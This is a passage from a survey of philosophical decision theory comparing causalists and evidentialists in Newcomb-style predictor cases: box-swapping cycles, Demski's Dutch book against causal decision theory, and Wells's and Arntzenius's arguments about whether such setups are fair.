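Joyce's reply to the Damascus case was that the traveller should not pay for the coin because each city already offers her the same odds. Ahmed points out that this reasoning favours taking the $1,000. Suppose the agent thinks the million is equally likely to be in either box. She is then 50% confident that box A is certain to make her rich and 50% confident that it is certain to leave her with nothing, and likewise for box B. In five minutes she can choose between the same two gambles. By Joyce's standard the later gambles are just as good as the present ones, and they come with $1,000. Ahmed says that by refusing the money she gives up "a $1K bonus for a gamble that you would have got anyway".

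Joyce's reasoning about the two vials does not justify refusing to wait. He could say that the agent expects her later self to pick the empty box, but Ahmed stipulates that she is just as likely to pick it now. The person with the vials buys protection from a later choice she distrusts, whereas the agent who refuses the $1,000 makes the same poor choice five minutes earlier.

*Frustration and Delay* also finds an irony in the case. Causalists often say that a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem throws away $1,000 that she knows in advance is free, since taking it would not affect whether she gets the million. The same is true of the $1,000 that they refuse here. Causalists who defend two-boxing by dominance can reply that it is better whatever the predictor forecast, while waiting is not better than each box in every column of the table. Those who argue only that nobody should turn down free money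 have to explain why this money is different.

### Swapping a box for the next one

A causalist who refuses the $1,000 has the excuse that she never finds a choice she is content with. She lacks that excuse in a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, where the only choice she can settle on loses money. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. She knows from the start that she will be able to swap. Schwarz calls this version Utility Cycle with Switching.

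A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and an invoice for $100 in the remaining one. The table gives each box's value before any payment for swapping.

| | Forecast that she ends with A | Forecast that she ends with B | Forecast that she ends with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Ends with box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
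| Ends with box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose the predictor never errs and she first takes box A. She will end up with A if she keeps it or B if she swaps, so he must have predicted A or B.

| | Forecast A (she keeps her box) | Forecast B (she swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep box A | $0 | −$100 |
| Pay $60 for box B | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both columns, so a causalist swaps. The boxes are symmetrical, so she would also have swapped if she had started with B or C. This second choice has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with swapping in place of two-boxing. Once she is sure she will swap, she is also sure that box A contains a bill for $100 and box B is empty. She can settle on swapping because she would still rather lose $60 than $100.

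The predictor foresaw the swap, so the causalist gets an empty box and is $60 down. Someone who keeps her first box also finds it empty but has paid nothing. An evidentialist expects whichever box she ends up with to be empty, so she does not pay to swap. The causalist could also have taken box B first and kept it, which would have left her exactly $60 better off than taking A and swapping, whatever the predictor had forecast.

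Gallow's own predictor is right only 80% of the time, and his errors are split evenly between the other two boxes. For someone who starts with A, there is therefore a 10% chance that he predicted C. If he did, A holds $100 and B holds a bill for $100, so swapping A for B is $260 worse than keeping A. In the other 90% of cases, swapping is $40 better. Overall, swapping still looks better by 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 260 = $10. But the box she ends up with is as likely to hold a bill for $100 as it is to hold $100, so on average she loses the $60 she paid to swap.

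The predictor could be much less accurate than this and still make money from her. If he is right with probability q and his errors are evenly divided, she will pay any fee below 150q − 50 dollars. The limit is $70 if he is right 80% of the time, $25 if he is right half the time, and $10 if he is right 40% of the time. Any predictor who beats the one-in-three accuracy of random guessing can charge her a fee, and her average loss equals that fee.

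Schwarz's preferred versions of CDT do not help her at the second stage. The argument relies only on a weak principle that Gallow calls Minimal CDT. Under this principle, she must take one of two options if it would have the higher causal expected utility whichever one she chose. Gallow's own alternative to orthodox CDT includes the principle, and so do the versions in which an agent deliberates until she reaches an equilibrium.

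### Preferences that form a cycle

The causalist keeps paying to move to the next box because her preferences between pairs of boxes form a cycle. She prefers B when only A and B are available, C when only B and C are available, and A when only C and A are available.

Such preferences seem to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the relevant form of this principle, adding an irrelevant option can't make an impermissible choice permissible. In an old story, a man offered steak or chicken orders steak, but switches to chicken when he hears there is also fish. The causalist seems to do something similar. When only boxes A and B are available, taking A is impermissible because B is better. If taking A is permissible when C is also available, then adding C has made it permissible.

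Gallow defends her by arguing that C is not an irrelevant alternative. When C is available, A is better than C and C is better than B, which gives her a reason to prefer A to B that she does not have when C is unavailable. He therefore restricts the principle to added options that do not create a new cycle of this kind. The restriction answers the charge that Minimal CDT is inconsistent, but Gallow accepts that she still pays the $60.

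He also shows that she will pay just to have the boxes offered in a different order. In the first order, she can take A or go on to choose between B and C. She knows that if she passed up A she would take C, and she prefers A to C, so she takes A. In the second order, she can take B or go on to choose between A and C. If she passed up B she would take A, and she prefers B to A, so she takes B. The first order is free and the second costs $60. Since she knows where each leads, she is choosing between A for nothing and B for $60, and she pays. But she could also have got B for nothing in the first order, by passing up A and then taking B.

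### Can one person's selves be in a tragedy of the commons?

Gallow thinks a causalist should admit the loss but deny that it shows irrationality. He regards it as a tragedy of the commons among one person's successive selves, who can't coordinate. In the usual example, each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture, but together the herders destroy the pasture.

Schwarz agrees that several choices can lead to a bad result without any of them being irrational, but he rejects the comparison with the tragedy of the commons. The herders overgraze the pasture because each cares more about his own animals than about everyone's. If they all cared only about the total, none of them would add an animal that reduced it. The agent with the boxes, at both stages, cares only about her total winnings. Schwarz concludes that her earlier and later selves cannot be in the herders' situation because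 they share this aim, so something else must explain the loss.

A shared aim may not be enough to rule out such a conflict. In the version of Ahmed's insurance case that Spencer discusses, the earlier and later selves both want as much money as possible, but their different credences about the forecast put them in a prisoner's dilemma. Gallow could say that something similar happens here. The agent may think the three forecasts equally likely before she takes a box, but once she has taken box A, she can rule out a forecast of C if the predictor never errs.

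The comparison with a tragedy still fits poorly, because in a tragedy each person's act makes things worse for the group. Taking the first box does no harm, since the three boxes are equally good and the agent will pay to swap whichever one she takes. The whole loss comes from the swap. Schwarz also argues that the agent's earlier self would approve of swapping. If the predictor foresaw that she would swap, he put the bill in her first box and left the next one empty. If he foresaw that she would keep her first box, he left it empty and put $100 in the next. Swapping gains $40 in both cases, and she can work this out before she knows which box she will take.

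She always swaps when she makes the two choices separately, but she would avoid the loss if she could make them at the same time. She would then have six possible plans, since she could start with any of the three boxes and either keep it or swap it. Schwarz finds that her only equilibrium is to be evenly divided between the three plans in which she keeps her box, which costs her nothing.

This mismatch does not worry Schwarz, because the agent could not have settled on any of those plans. If she were sure that she would take A and keep it, she would expect to find $100 in B. CDT therefore never recommends a particular plan and then recommends abandoning it. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but she has still paid $60. Schwarz explains the loss by saying that the setup puts causalists at a disadvantage, as he thinks Newcomb's problem does.

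He admits that paying to swap looks stranger than paying to opt out of the seller's offer. Opting out at least prevents a foolish purchase, but the agent who swaps has no such reason to pay, since her first choice was no worse than her other options.

### Is the first choice stable?

Schwarz also asks which box the agent should take first, given that she expects to swap it. She can't settle on any of them. For example, if she is sure that she will take A and swap it for B, she expects B to be empty and C to hold $100, so she would rather start with B and swap it for C. Schwarz argues that being evenly divided between the boxes is not an equilibrium either, if the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end. He values that state at −$160 and each box taken by itself at −$60 on average, so she would have a reason to leave that state. He concludes that the first stage has no equilibrium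 and is inclined to say that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the three boxes.

The figure of −$160 appears to be a slip. It includes the $60 fee, but it counts the contents of the box she first takes instead of the box she ends up with. Suppose the predictor forecast that she would take A and swap it for B. Box A then holds a bill for $100, but she gives that box up and receives B, which is empty, so she loses only $60. Schwarz's table of the six complete plans has the correct figure. With the same correction, the first stage looks like this:

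| | Forecast A, then B | Forecast B, then C | Forecast C, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A, swap for B | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |
| Take B, swap for C | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| Take C, swap for A | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |

When she is evenly divided, the three forecasts are equally likely, and each row averages −$60. Her indecision is also worth −$60, because the predictor will have foreseen whichever box she ends up taking. She therefore has no reason to leave that state, so the first stage has an equilibrium.

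The correction makes the case worse for a causalist. CDT allows her to be undecided about the first box, then requires her to pay $60 whichever box she takes. If the first stage had no equilibrium, she could say that the trouble began with a choice for which CDT recommended no option. She could not have used that excuse when paying for a different order of boxes anyway, because she can settle on every choice there.

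She can avoid the loss if the predictor cannot foresee how her indecision will end. As Schwarz notes in an exchange with Gallow, the three forecasts are then still equally likely after she has taken a box. Keeping the box is worth $0 on average and swapping it is worth −$60, so she keeps it.

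## Bets on one's own choice wherever the two theories value it differently

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has looked for a general way to construct such cases. He argues that whenever an agent's causal expectation for an act differs from her expectation conditional on performing it, a bookmaker can add two trades to her decision which together are certain to lose her money. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed similar ideas at about the same time, but argue from particular cases such as the Adversarial Offer.

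### Selling a contract and buying it back

Demski posted a first version of the argument in 2019 and a revised one in 2020. To illustrate the revised version, suppose an agent may take one of two closed boxes, A or B, for free. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $100 in the box he expected her to leave. This is Death in Damascus with money at stake. A causalist ends her deliberation equally inclined to take either box, and thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either. Her causal expectation for taking box A is therefore $50, but her expectation conditional on taking it is only $10.

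Just before she chooses, a bookmaker offers to sell her a contract for $10. If she takes box A and it is empty, he pays her $50. If she takes box A and it holds the $100, she pays him $50. If she takes box B, the contract is void. She thinks she is 50% likely to take box A, and 90% likely to find it empty if she does. The contract is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $50) = $20 to her, so she buys it.

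The bookmaker then offers to buy the contract back for $5, and she must answer as part of her choice of box. The figures in the table include the $10 she has already paid.

| | $100 is in A | $100 is in B | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A, keep the contract | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Take A, sell it back | $95 | −$5 | $45 |
| Take B, keep the contract | −$10 | $90 | $40 |
| Take B, sell it back | −$5 | $95 | $45 |

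She sells the contract whichever box she takes. With box B the contract is void, so she gives up nothing for the $5. With box A, she thinks the contract is as likely to cost her $50 as to bring her $50, so she values it at nothing. She has paid $10 and got $5 back, so wherever the money is, she ends up $5 poorer than if she had refused both trades.

If she takes box A, selling the contract is a worse mistake than one would think from the $5 alone, because she gives up a certain $40 for a 10% chance of $95 and a 90% chance of losing $5. An evidentialist would take box A and keep the contract. Like the Frustrater's envelope, this is a safe option that CDT never recommends.

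The same steps work for any act a whose causal expectation U(a) differs from its conditional expectation V(a). The contract applies only if the agent performs a. It pays U(a) minus her actual winnings if U(a) is higher than V(a), and her winnings minus U(a) if U(a) is lower. Let P(a) be her credence that she will perform a. Before she chooses, the contract is worth P(a) × |U(a) − V(a)| to her. While she is choosing, she values it at zero whether she is considering a, because she then expects to win U(a), or another act, because the contract then doesn't apply. The bookmaker can sell her the contract for any price below its initial value to her and buy it back for half that price. He needs to know only U(a), V(a) and P(a), which she also knows.

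### What changed from the first version

Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) puts the trades in a different order. When the traveller in Damascus chooses a city, she can in the same act make a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives. CDT values this bet using a 50% chance of survival, which gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she takes it. Right after she acts, the bookmaker offers her 0.5 if she promises to pay him 3 should she survive. By then she is sure that Death foresaw her choice, so she accepts. If she survives, the two payments of 3 cancel, and if she dies, neither is made, so she loses 0.5 either way.

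Alex Appel objected that this does not generalize. In Appel's example, an agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. She would almost never go right unless a cosmic ray had scrambled her thinking, and she loses 1,000 if one hits her. So U(right) is −10, but V(right) is about −1,010. To exploit this difference, the bookmaker has to get her to bet on going right as part of her choice, for instance by charging 1 for a bet that pays 12 if she goes right unharmed. But going right is then worth about 1, which makes it her best option. It is therefore no longer evidence of a cosmic ray, and the two values no longer differ. Appel concluded that Demski had a Dutch book for Death in Damascus but not for every case in which the two expectations differ.

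Demski replied by reversing the order. In the revised version the agent first bets on her future act, using conditional expectations, and then undoes the bet while choosing, using causal ones. When she chooses, she considers the contract worthless whichever act she performs, so it gives her no reason to switch. Demski still has to assume that buying the contract does not change how likely she is to perform each act. He says that Dutch book arguments usually make such assumptions, and that the bookmaker can make the contract a thousand times smaller, since a tiny bet will not change her mind unless two acts are exactly tied. The acts are tied in Death in Damascus, but a tie does no harm in the example with the boxes, because selling the contract adds the same $5 to both options.

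### Whether she sees the second trade coming

The traveller in the first version knows from the start that she will reverse her bet at a loss. She bets anyway because refusing would not save her from the second trade, which the bookmaker will offer either way.

The revised version lacks this feature. A sophisticated causalist who knows that she will sell the contract for $5 will not pay $10 for it. Demski comes close to saying so himself when he answers the suggestion that she learns between the trades which act she is performing. He replies that she observes nothing new, and that considering an act is not the same as knowing that one will perform it. He adds that if she is going to sell the contract whatever she learns, she should not have bought it. So the revised book, as Demski presents it, works only on an agent who does not expect the second offer or does not plan for it.

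The device from the first version fixes this. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers everyone $5 for a promise to pay him whatever the contract would pay its holder. The agent will accept, since she will then value that promise at zero. The evening before, she expects the promise to cost her $20 on average, for a net loss of $15. If she buys the contract for $10, the contract and the promise cancel and she loses only $5. She knowingly accepts this loss to protect herself from her later choice, as the buyer in the Opt-Out case did.

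### Acts she is unlikely to perform

The less likely she is to perform the act, the less the contract is worth to her, because it is void if she doesn't. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, suppose a two-boxer thinks she will take one box with probability p. A contract on one-boxing is then worth 980,000 × p × (1 − p) dollars to her, which limits what the bookmaker can take.

| Her credence that she will one-box | Value of the contract to her |
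|---|---|
| 10% | $88,200 |
| 1% | $9,702 |
| 0.01% | $98 |
| 0 | $0 |

In a traditional Dutch book argument, any sure loss, however small, counts as a failure of rationality. Demski requires only that agents with limited computing power avoid losing too much, because they will always lose something to a clever bookmaker. By that standard, an agent might reasonably let the two expectations differ for acts she hardly ever performs.

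If she is certain that she won't perform the act, there is no Dutch book. V(a) is undefined unless one adds a rule to supply it, and she won't pay anything for the contract. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, had already noted that nobody can make a Dutch book from beliefs that are all about the consequences of something that never happens. He later found a weaker result for these acts. The bookmaker can pay her to take on a contract and then offer to cancel it for a fee, and CDT will rank performing the act and paying the fee above performing the act alone. But the bookmaker makes money only if she does what she was certain she wouldn't do.

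### Acts that happen by accident

A causalist who knows how she decides can often work out what she will do. In a critique that MIRI (2021) called thoughtful, Alex Mennen says the argument fails once one specifies where the positive probabilities come from. For instance, they might come from accidents, if every act has some small chance of happening whatever the agent intends.

Another commenter gives the example of someone who does not want to press a button but buys insurance because a seizure might make her press it. After deciding not to press, she would be foolish to treat the insurance as void and sell it for a few pennies, because she could still have the seizure. Mennen points out that the causal expectation for an act concerns what would follow from choosing it, so it is the wrong figure for valuing a contract that matters only if she performs the act by accident. An agent who understands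 this keeps the contract in case of such an accident and avoids the sure loss.

Mennen also considers an agent who is unsure what she will do because she expects to learn something first. If the contract is written in terms of her present causal expectation, she may value the act differently by the time she chooses, and then she may not want to sell. If it is written in terms of her future expectation, she doesn't buy it, because it can be worth something only if she performs an act that looks inferior at the time, and she knows she won't.

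Demski answers that an agent can follow a fixed procedure without knowing its result in advance, because working out the best act takes time and computing power. He also says that CDT is supposed to advise everyone, including people who sometimes act at random, and that it advises them to accept a Dutch book. The first answer seems right, and it adds a source of uncertainty missing from Mennen's two examples. The second does not address the point about accidents, since a causalist can say that her options are her possible decisions, not the movements that might follow. Neither of Mennen's examples helps the agent with the two boxes, though, because she would not take either box by accident and she expects no news.

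### Betting on what one controls

A different objection is that Dutch book arguments do not apply to bets on one's own choices. Suppose someone offers you, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if you raise your left hand. You will buy it and raise your hand, so your willingness to buy does not show how likely you previously thought you were to raise it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued on similar grounds that a person who is deliberating has no credences about which option she will choose. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) sets out their argument. If credences are tied to betting rates, it makes no sense to have a credence that you will choose an option, because whether you bet on it depends on how much you stand to gain and how much you like the option, not on the odds.

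Rabinowicz challenges Levi's thesis, and Levi defended it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments for it, including those about betting. If Levi is right, the agent with the two boxes cannot calculate the contract's $20 value while she is deliberating. But the bookmaker could sell it to her the day before, when she is only predicting what she will do. Causalists who rely on equilibria of deliberation, as many do in Death in Damascus, cannot accept Levi's thesis.

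Demski thinks that bets on one's own acts are nothing special, since people can bet on an election in which they also vote. He also repeats an argument he has seen philosophers use. In it, an imp sits on your shoulder, watches you and predicts what you will do. The ordinary laws of probability apply to the imp's predictions, so they should also apply to your predictions about yourself. A commenter replied that the imp never has to choose, so it never reaches the stage at which it would sell the contract back. Demski accepted this, but said that the imp would still predict as an evidentialist does. He concedes that different laws might govern beliefs about acts we control, but he doesn't know what they would be.

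### What a two-boxer must deny

If the recipe works, an agent's causal and conditional expectations must agree for every act to which she gives a positive probability. A two-boxer can accept this and still take both boxes, provided she is certain that she will. The two theories then agree about what two-boxing is worth to her, and no bookmaker can sell her a contract on one-boxing. Demski allows this reply but calls it a significant concession, because it does not cover Death in Damascus, where a causalist cannot be certain of either act. Appel's verdict on the first version therefore also holds for the revised one, as long as the causalist knows what she will do.

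Two-boxers who are less sure of themselves have to deny that an agent should value a contract the same when she buys it as when she sells it moments later. They can appeal again to the difference between predicting an act and choosing one. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008) offers them some support with a game in which causalists lose $5 each while evidentialists gain $5 on average, because each player meets someone who follows the same theory. A causalist who had refused to play her part would have expected to lose $15. Schwarz concludes that her loss does not reveal inconsistent values, as a Dutch book is supposed to. That defence is weaker against Demski's bookmaker, since the agent could have refused both trades in his revised version and lost nothing.

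In the unstable cases, a causalist could also deny that she ever reaches the state in which she sells. One commenter on the first version suggested that she might go on reconsidering forever. On Schwarz's preferred way of valuing indecision, selling the contract while undecided between the boxes is worth only $5 if the predictor foresees how her indecision ends, so it is not an equilibrium. Being resolved to take box A and keep the contract is worth $40. If she had a reason to adopt a backup rule that chose the best unstable state, it would have her take box A and keep the contract, at the bookmaker's expense.

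Demski first concluded that CDT should equal EDT. He no longer thinks the argument supports EDT, partly because of Troll Bridge. In that problem, an evidentialist who reasons logically about her own acts decides not to cross a bridge that she could have crossed safely. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski 2021) he still rejects any theory that permits two-boxing. He wants an agent's causal expectations to come to match its conditional ones as it learns, without being calculated from them, so that the two can still differ in hypothetical reasoning like that in Troll Bridge. He had not yet worked out such a theory.

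He also does not seem to have published a formal theorem. In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (Demski 2019), he asked readers what the general result would be and what it would have to assume. One reader proposed another single case, a game for a large crowd of causalists. Each player says "sensible", which earns $1, or "exceptional", which earns nothing. Then everyone in the majority loses $2 and everyone in the minority gains $2. The causal expected utilities of the two answers add up to $1, so one of them always looks worth at least 50 cents. If the players all reason alike, they all end up in the majority and lose money. The only other reply to his question is a link to the revised argument.

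## Whether the setups are unfair, and cases in which evidentialists lose

Causalists can explain all the losses in these cases the way they answer "Why ain'cha rich?", by saying that the predictor gives them worse options than he gives evidentialists, so their losses reflect their circumstances and not their reasoning. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), illustrates this with an observer who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone he judges to have blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer, but nobody would say that they chose better, because they knew their own eye colour and left $1,000 behind. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have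 the kind of brain he rewards.

On this view, average winnings show who reasons well only if the people compared face the same circumstances, by which Wells means the same dependency hypothesis. Schwarz also wants to compare agents for whom everything outside their control is the same.

### Testing the complaint

The payoffs in each case show what an agent could have had. The table is based on the assumptions that the predictor forecast correctly and that, in Psycho Insurance, the causalist presses the button and the evidentialist does not.

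| Case | Open to the causalist | She gets | Open to the evidentialist | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Three boxes, after taking box A | −$100 or −$60 | −$60 | $0 or $40 | $0 |
| Psycho Insurance | −$1.50, −$1, −$0.50 or $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.50, $0, $0.50 or $1 | $0.50 |
| Adversarial Offer | −$1, $0 or $2 | −$1 | $0 or $2 | $0 |
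| Frustrater | $0, $40 or $100 | $0 | $40 or $50 | $40 |

The complaint applies to Newcomb's problem, where the causalist takes the better of two poor options, and to the second choice in the three-box cycle, where she pays $60 to swap. Schwarz imagines watching many people play that game with the boxes open. Causalists find a bill in their first box and evidentialists find theirs empty, so the predictor has in effect filled the boxes according to the theory each player follows.

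Schwarz admits that the causalist's options are no worse at the first stage. The three boxes always hold $100, nothing and a bill for $100, so she could have taken the box with $100 and kept it. He denies that she brought her later trouble on herself, because the same thing would have happened whichever box she took. That seems right, but then the complaint explains only why she pays to swap, not why she does badly in a game that offers everyone equally good prizes.

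In the Adversarial Offer, the causalist faces worse options than the evidentialist, since one of her boxes is empty. But she ends up with the worst of her three options when she could have kept her dollar. Against the Frustrater, the best prize available to her is twice the best prize available to the evidentialist.

She will answer that she couldn't tell which box held the money. But the complaint was that the predictor had left her no better option, and here she had one. Comparing only people who face the same boxes doesn't help her either. If the seller is right 75% of the time and makes each kind of error equally often, causalists who face one empty box lose 57 cents on average, while anyone who walks away from the same boxes loses nothing. Causalists do better than those who walk away only in the rare cases when both boxes are full. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxers do better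 than one-boxers whatever the opaque box contains.

Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that any theory does badly where someone rewards its rival, but their point that the buyer could have walked away still holds. Walking away pays $0 whatever the seller forecast, so his forecast cannot have taken that option from her. The same is true in the Opt-Out version, where he doesn't try to forecast whether she will pay. In Psycho Insurance, the complaint of unfairness explains why the causalist makes no money but not why she loses 50 cents. The complaint doesn't fit the Damascus case or Frustration and Delay at all, because Death is in one of the two cities, and the million in one of the two boxes, whichever theory the agent follows.

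Not every harm that a causalist seems to do herself is voluntary in this sense. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short philosophical play, features a Professor Causey who keeps touching electrical outlets and getting shocked, while other people walk past unharmed. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them if they touch it and gives them a slightly stronger shock from a distance if they don't. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock either way, and plays a tune if touched. By the time Causey reaches an outlet, the only available outcomes are the ordinary shock and the stronger one. Causey can therefore make the causalist's complaint that no better outcome was available, which the buyer of an empty box can't make.

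In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have. That standard suits Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever she would otherwise have had, but it seems less useful for defending someone who regularly pays a dollar for an empty box.

### Whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity

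Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the complaint, which he calls the "opportunity defence", even in Newcomb's problem. He compares it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt from the debate about free will. In Ahmed's version, Jones votes by pressing a button marked M for McCain or O for Obama. Black, who wants Obama to win, has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to press M. If it does, Black will alter the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones presses O of his own accord, and Black does nothing. Many philosophers would say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

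Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Pressing M now corresponds to one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because he could have pressed M and Black's arrangements left him no opportunity to press M without getting it.

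A causalist can reply that the machine was working normally when Jones chose, so pressing M would have paid nothing. But by the same reasoning, pressing M in the voting booth would have recorded a vote for McCain, so she has to reject the usual judgement about Frankfurt's cases. Ahmed claims only that she can't both accept that judgement and keep the opportunity defence.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

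Causalists have also tried to show that evidentialists lose money. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007, published in a journal in 2008) describes a long series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. Before each game, an agent must bet on one of the teams.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

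Just before an evidentialist bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she learns that she will win, she reasons that a bet on the Red Sox will make her $2 and a bet on the Yankees only $1. If she learns that she will lose, she reasons that a bet on the Red Sox will lose her $1 and a bet on the Yankees $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox. Because the Red Sox lose 90% of the games, she loses 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = 70 cents a game on average. According to Arntzenius, a causalist always bets on the Yankees and makes 70 cents a game on average.

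Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population of bets. Suppose someone resolves to bet on the Yankees if the predictor tells her she will win, and on the Red Sox if he tells her she will lose. When the Red Sox are going to win, either prediction will be false.

Wells explains the objection about averages. Before an evidentialist hears from the predictor, she expects bets on the Red Sox to lose money, but she would not bet on them at that stage. Once she has heard from him, she should compare herself with people who have heard the same thing. Whether those people know they will win or know they will lose, the ones who bet on the Red Sox end up $1 better off. Schwarz replies that Ahmed is now judging a decision rule by its expected payoff conditional on the agent's information, which already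 assumes EDT.

Wells also finds that a causalist can't count on making 70 cents a game. The causalist prefers to bet on the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win. If she learns that she will lose her bet, she knows that the Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox. So she prefers to bet on the Yankees only while she is more than two-thirds confident that she won't. Her preference is unstable, as in Death in Damascus. She would pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, and so would an evidentialist.

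### Paying not to look

In an older example, both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. An evidentialist takes both, because she can already see their contents and her choice gives her no further evidence about them. But before she sees the contents, she would pay to commit herself to taking only one box. Her preferences therefore change over time in a way she can foresee, which makes EDT dynamically inconsistent.

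In Wells's version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses, or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% reliable, an evidentialist expects $900,000 before the fee if she doesn't look, because she will take one box. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look.

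In a crueller version from Elga's play, Professor Evidentia is about to give a visitor an electric shock, because doing so is evidence that the visitor escaped twenty shocks the week before. When the visitor tries to say what happened that week, Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would convince her that the new shock is pointless.

The evidentialist who pays not to look usually still ends up richer than the causalist, because the predictor rewards people who will take one box. A third agent does better than both by looking for free and then taking one box, even when she can see that both are full. Wells doesn't think this shows that the third agent is rational, since the predictor favours her too. To use the question "Why ain'cha rich?" against evidentialists, he needed a game in which the predictor has no influence on the prizes.

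### Wells's equal-opportunity case

In Wells's game Newcomb Coin Toss, a box contains a cheque for $6,000 if a fair coin landed heads and a bill for $4,000 if it landed tails. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. A predictor who has forecast whether she will pay then sets a light as follows.

| | Forecast that she buys | Forecast that she takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | On or off, by coin toss | On |
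| Box holds the bill | Off | On or off, by coin toss |

She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor never errs and an evidentialist looks. If the light is on, buying the box shows that it holds the cheque, so she is sure to gain $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-third chance that it holds the bill, so doing that is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free shows that it holds the bill, a certain loss of $4,000. Buying it leaves a one-third chance of the cheque and is worth 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000, or about −$3,667. She therefore buys the box in both cases. Wells shows that she also buys it if the predictor is only 99% reliable.

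The evidentialist can see before she looks that this is a bad plan. People who buy the box are as likely to get the cheque as the bill, so they lose $2,000 on average, while people who take it for free gain $1,000 on average. She therefore pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causalist sees that buying the box would leave her $3,000 worse off than taking it for free, whatever it holds, so she looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

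Wells argues that an evidentialist can't complain that the setup is unfair, as the causalist can in Newcomb's problem. A coin toss settles what is in the box before the predictor does anything, so both agents get the cheque half the time. Both also take the box for free, so a reliable predictor makes the same forecast about each of them and sets the light by the same rule. Their winnings differ only by the fee.

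The fee also avoids the objection to Arntzenius's example. If everyone had to look, evidentialists would buy the box and lose $2,000 on average, but they could reply, as Ahmed and Price did, that buyers do better than other people who see the same light, whether it is on or off. Buyers would do worse overall only because they find the light on a quarter of the time, while people who take the box for free find it on three-quarters of the time, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. In Wells's game, the evidentialist has to decide whether to look before she knows whether the light is on, and at that point she herself thinks it would be a mistake to look and buy.

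The evidentialist would lose nothing if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Some philosophers hold that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. Wells answers that causalists in this game can't bind themselves either, but they do well anyway. The same answer counts against causalists in the Opt-Out case, where neither agent can bind herself and only the causalist pays.

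### Ahmed's reply to Wells

Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in Wells's story and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though evidentialists typically also have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities for money as evidentialists but end up worse off.

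According to Weatherson (2024) in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed's main objection is that the two agents have different evidence at the first stage. The evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT if she looks, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Ahmed on this point in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, although they reject EDT.

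Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs, because the one-boxer expects the opaque box to be full and the two-boxer expects it to be empty. If different beliefs make a comparison unfair, evidentialists must give up their favourite argument. They must also stop comparing themselves with the causalist who pays on Monday in the Opt-Out case, since she too acts on what she knows about her later choice. The objection is weaker as a defence of the payments themselves, because each agent pays for something that would be useless to her if she could rely on herself later.

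### Weatherson's signalling game

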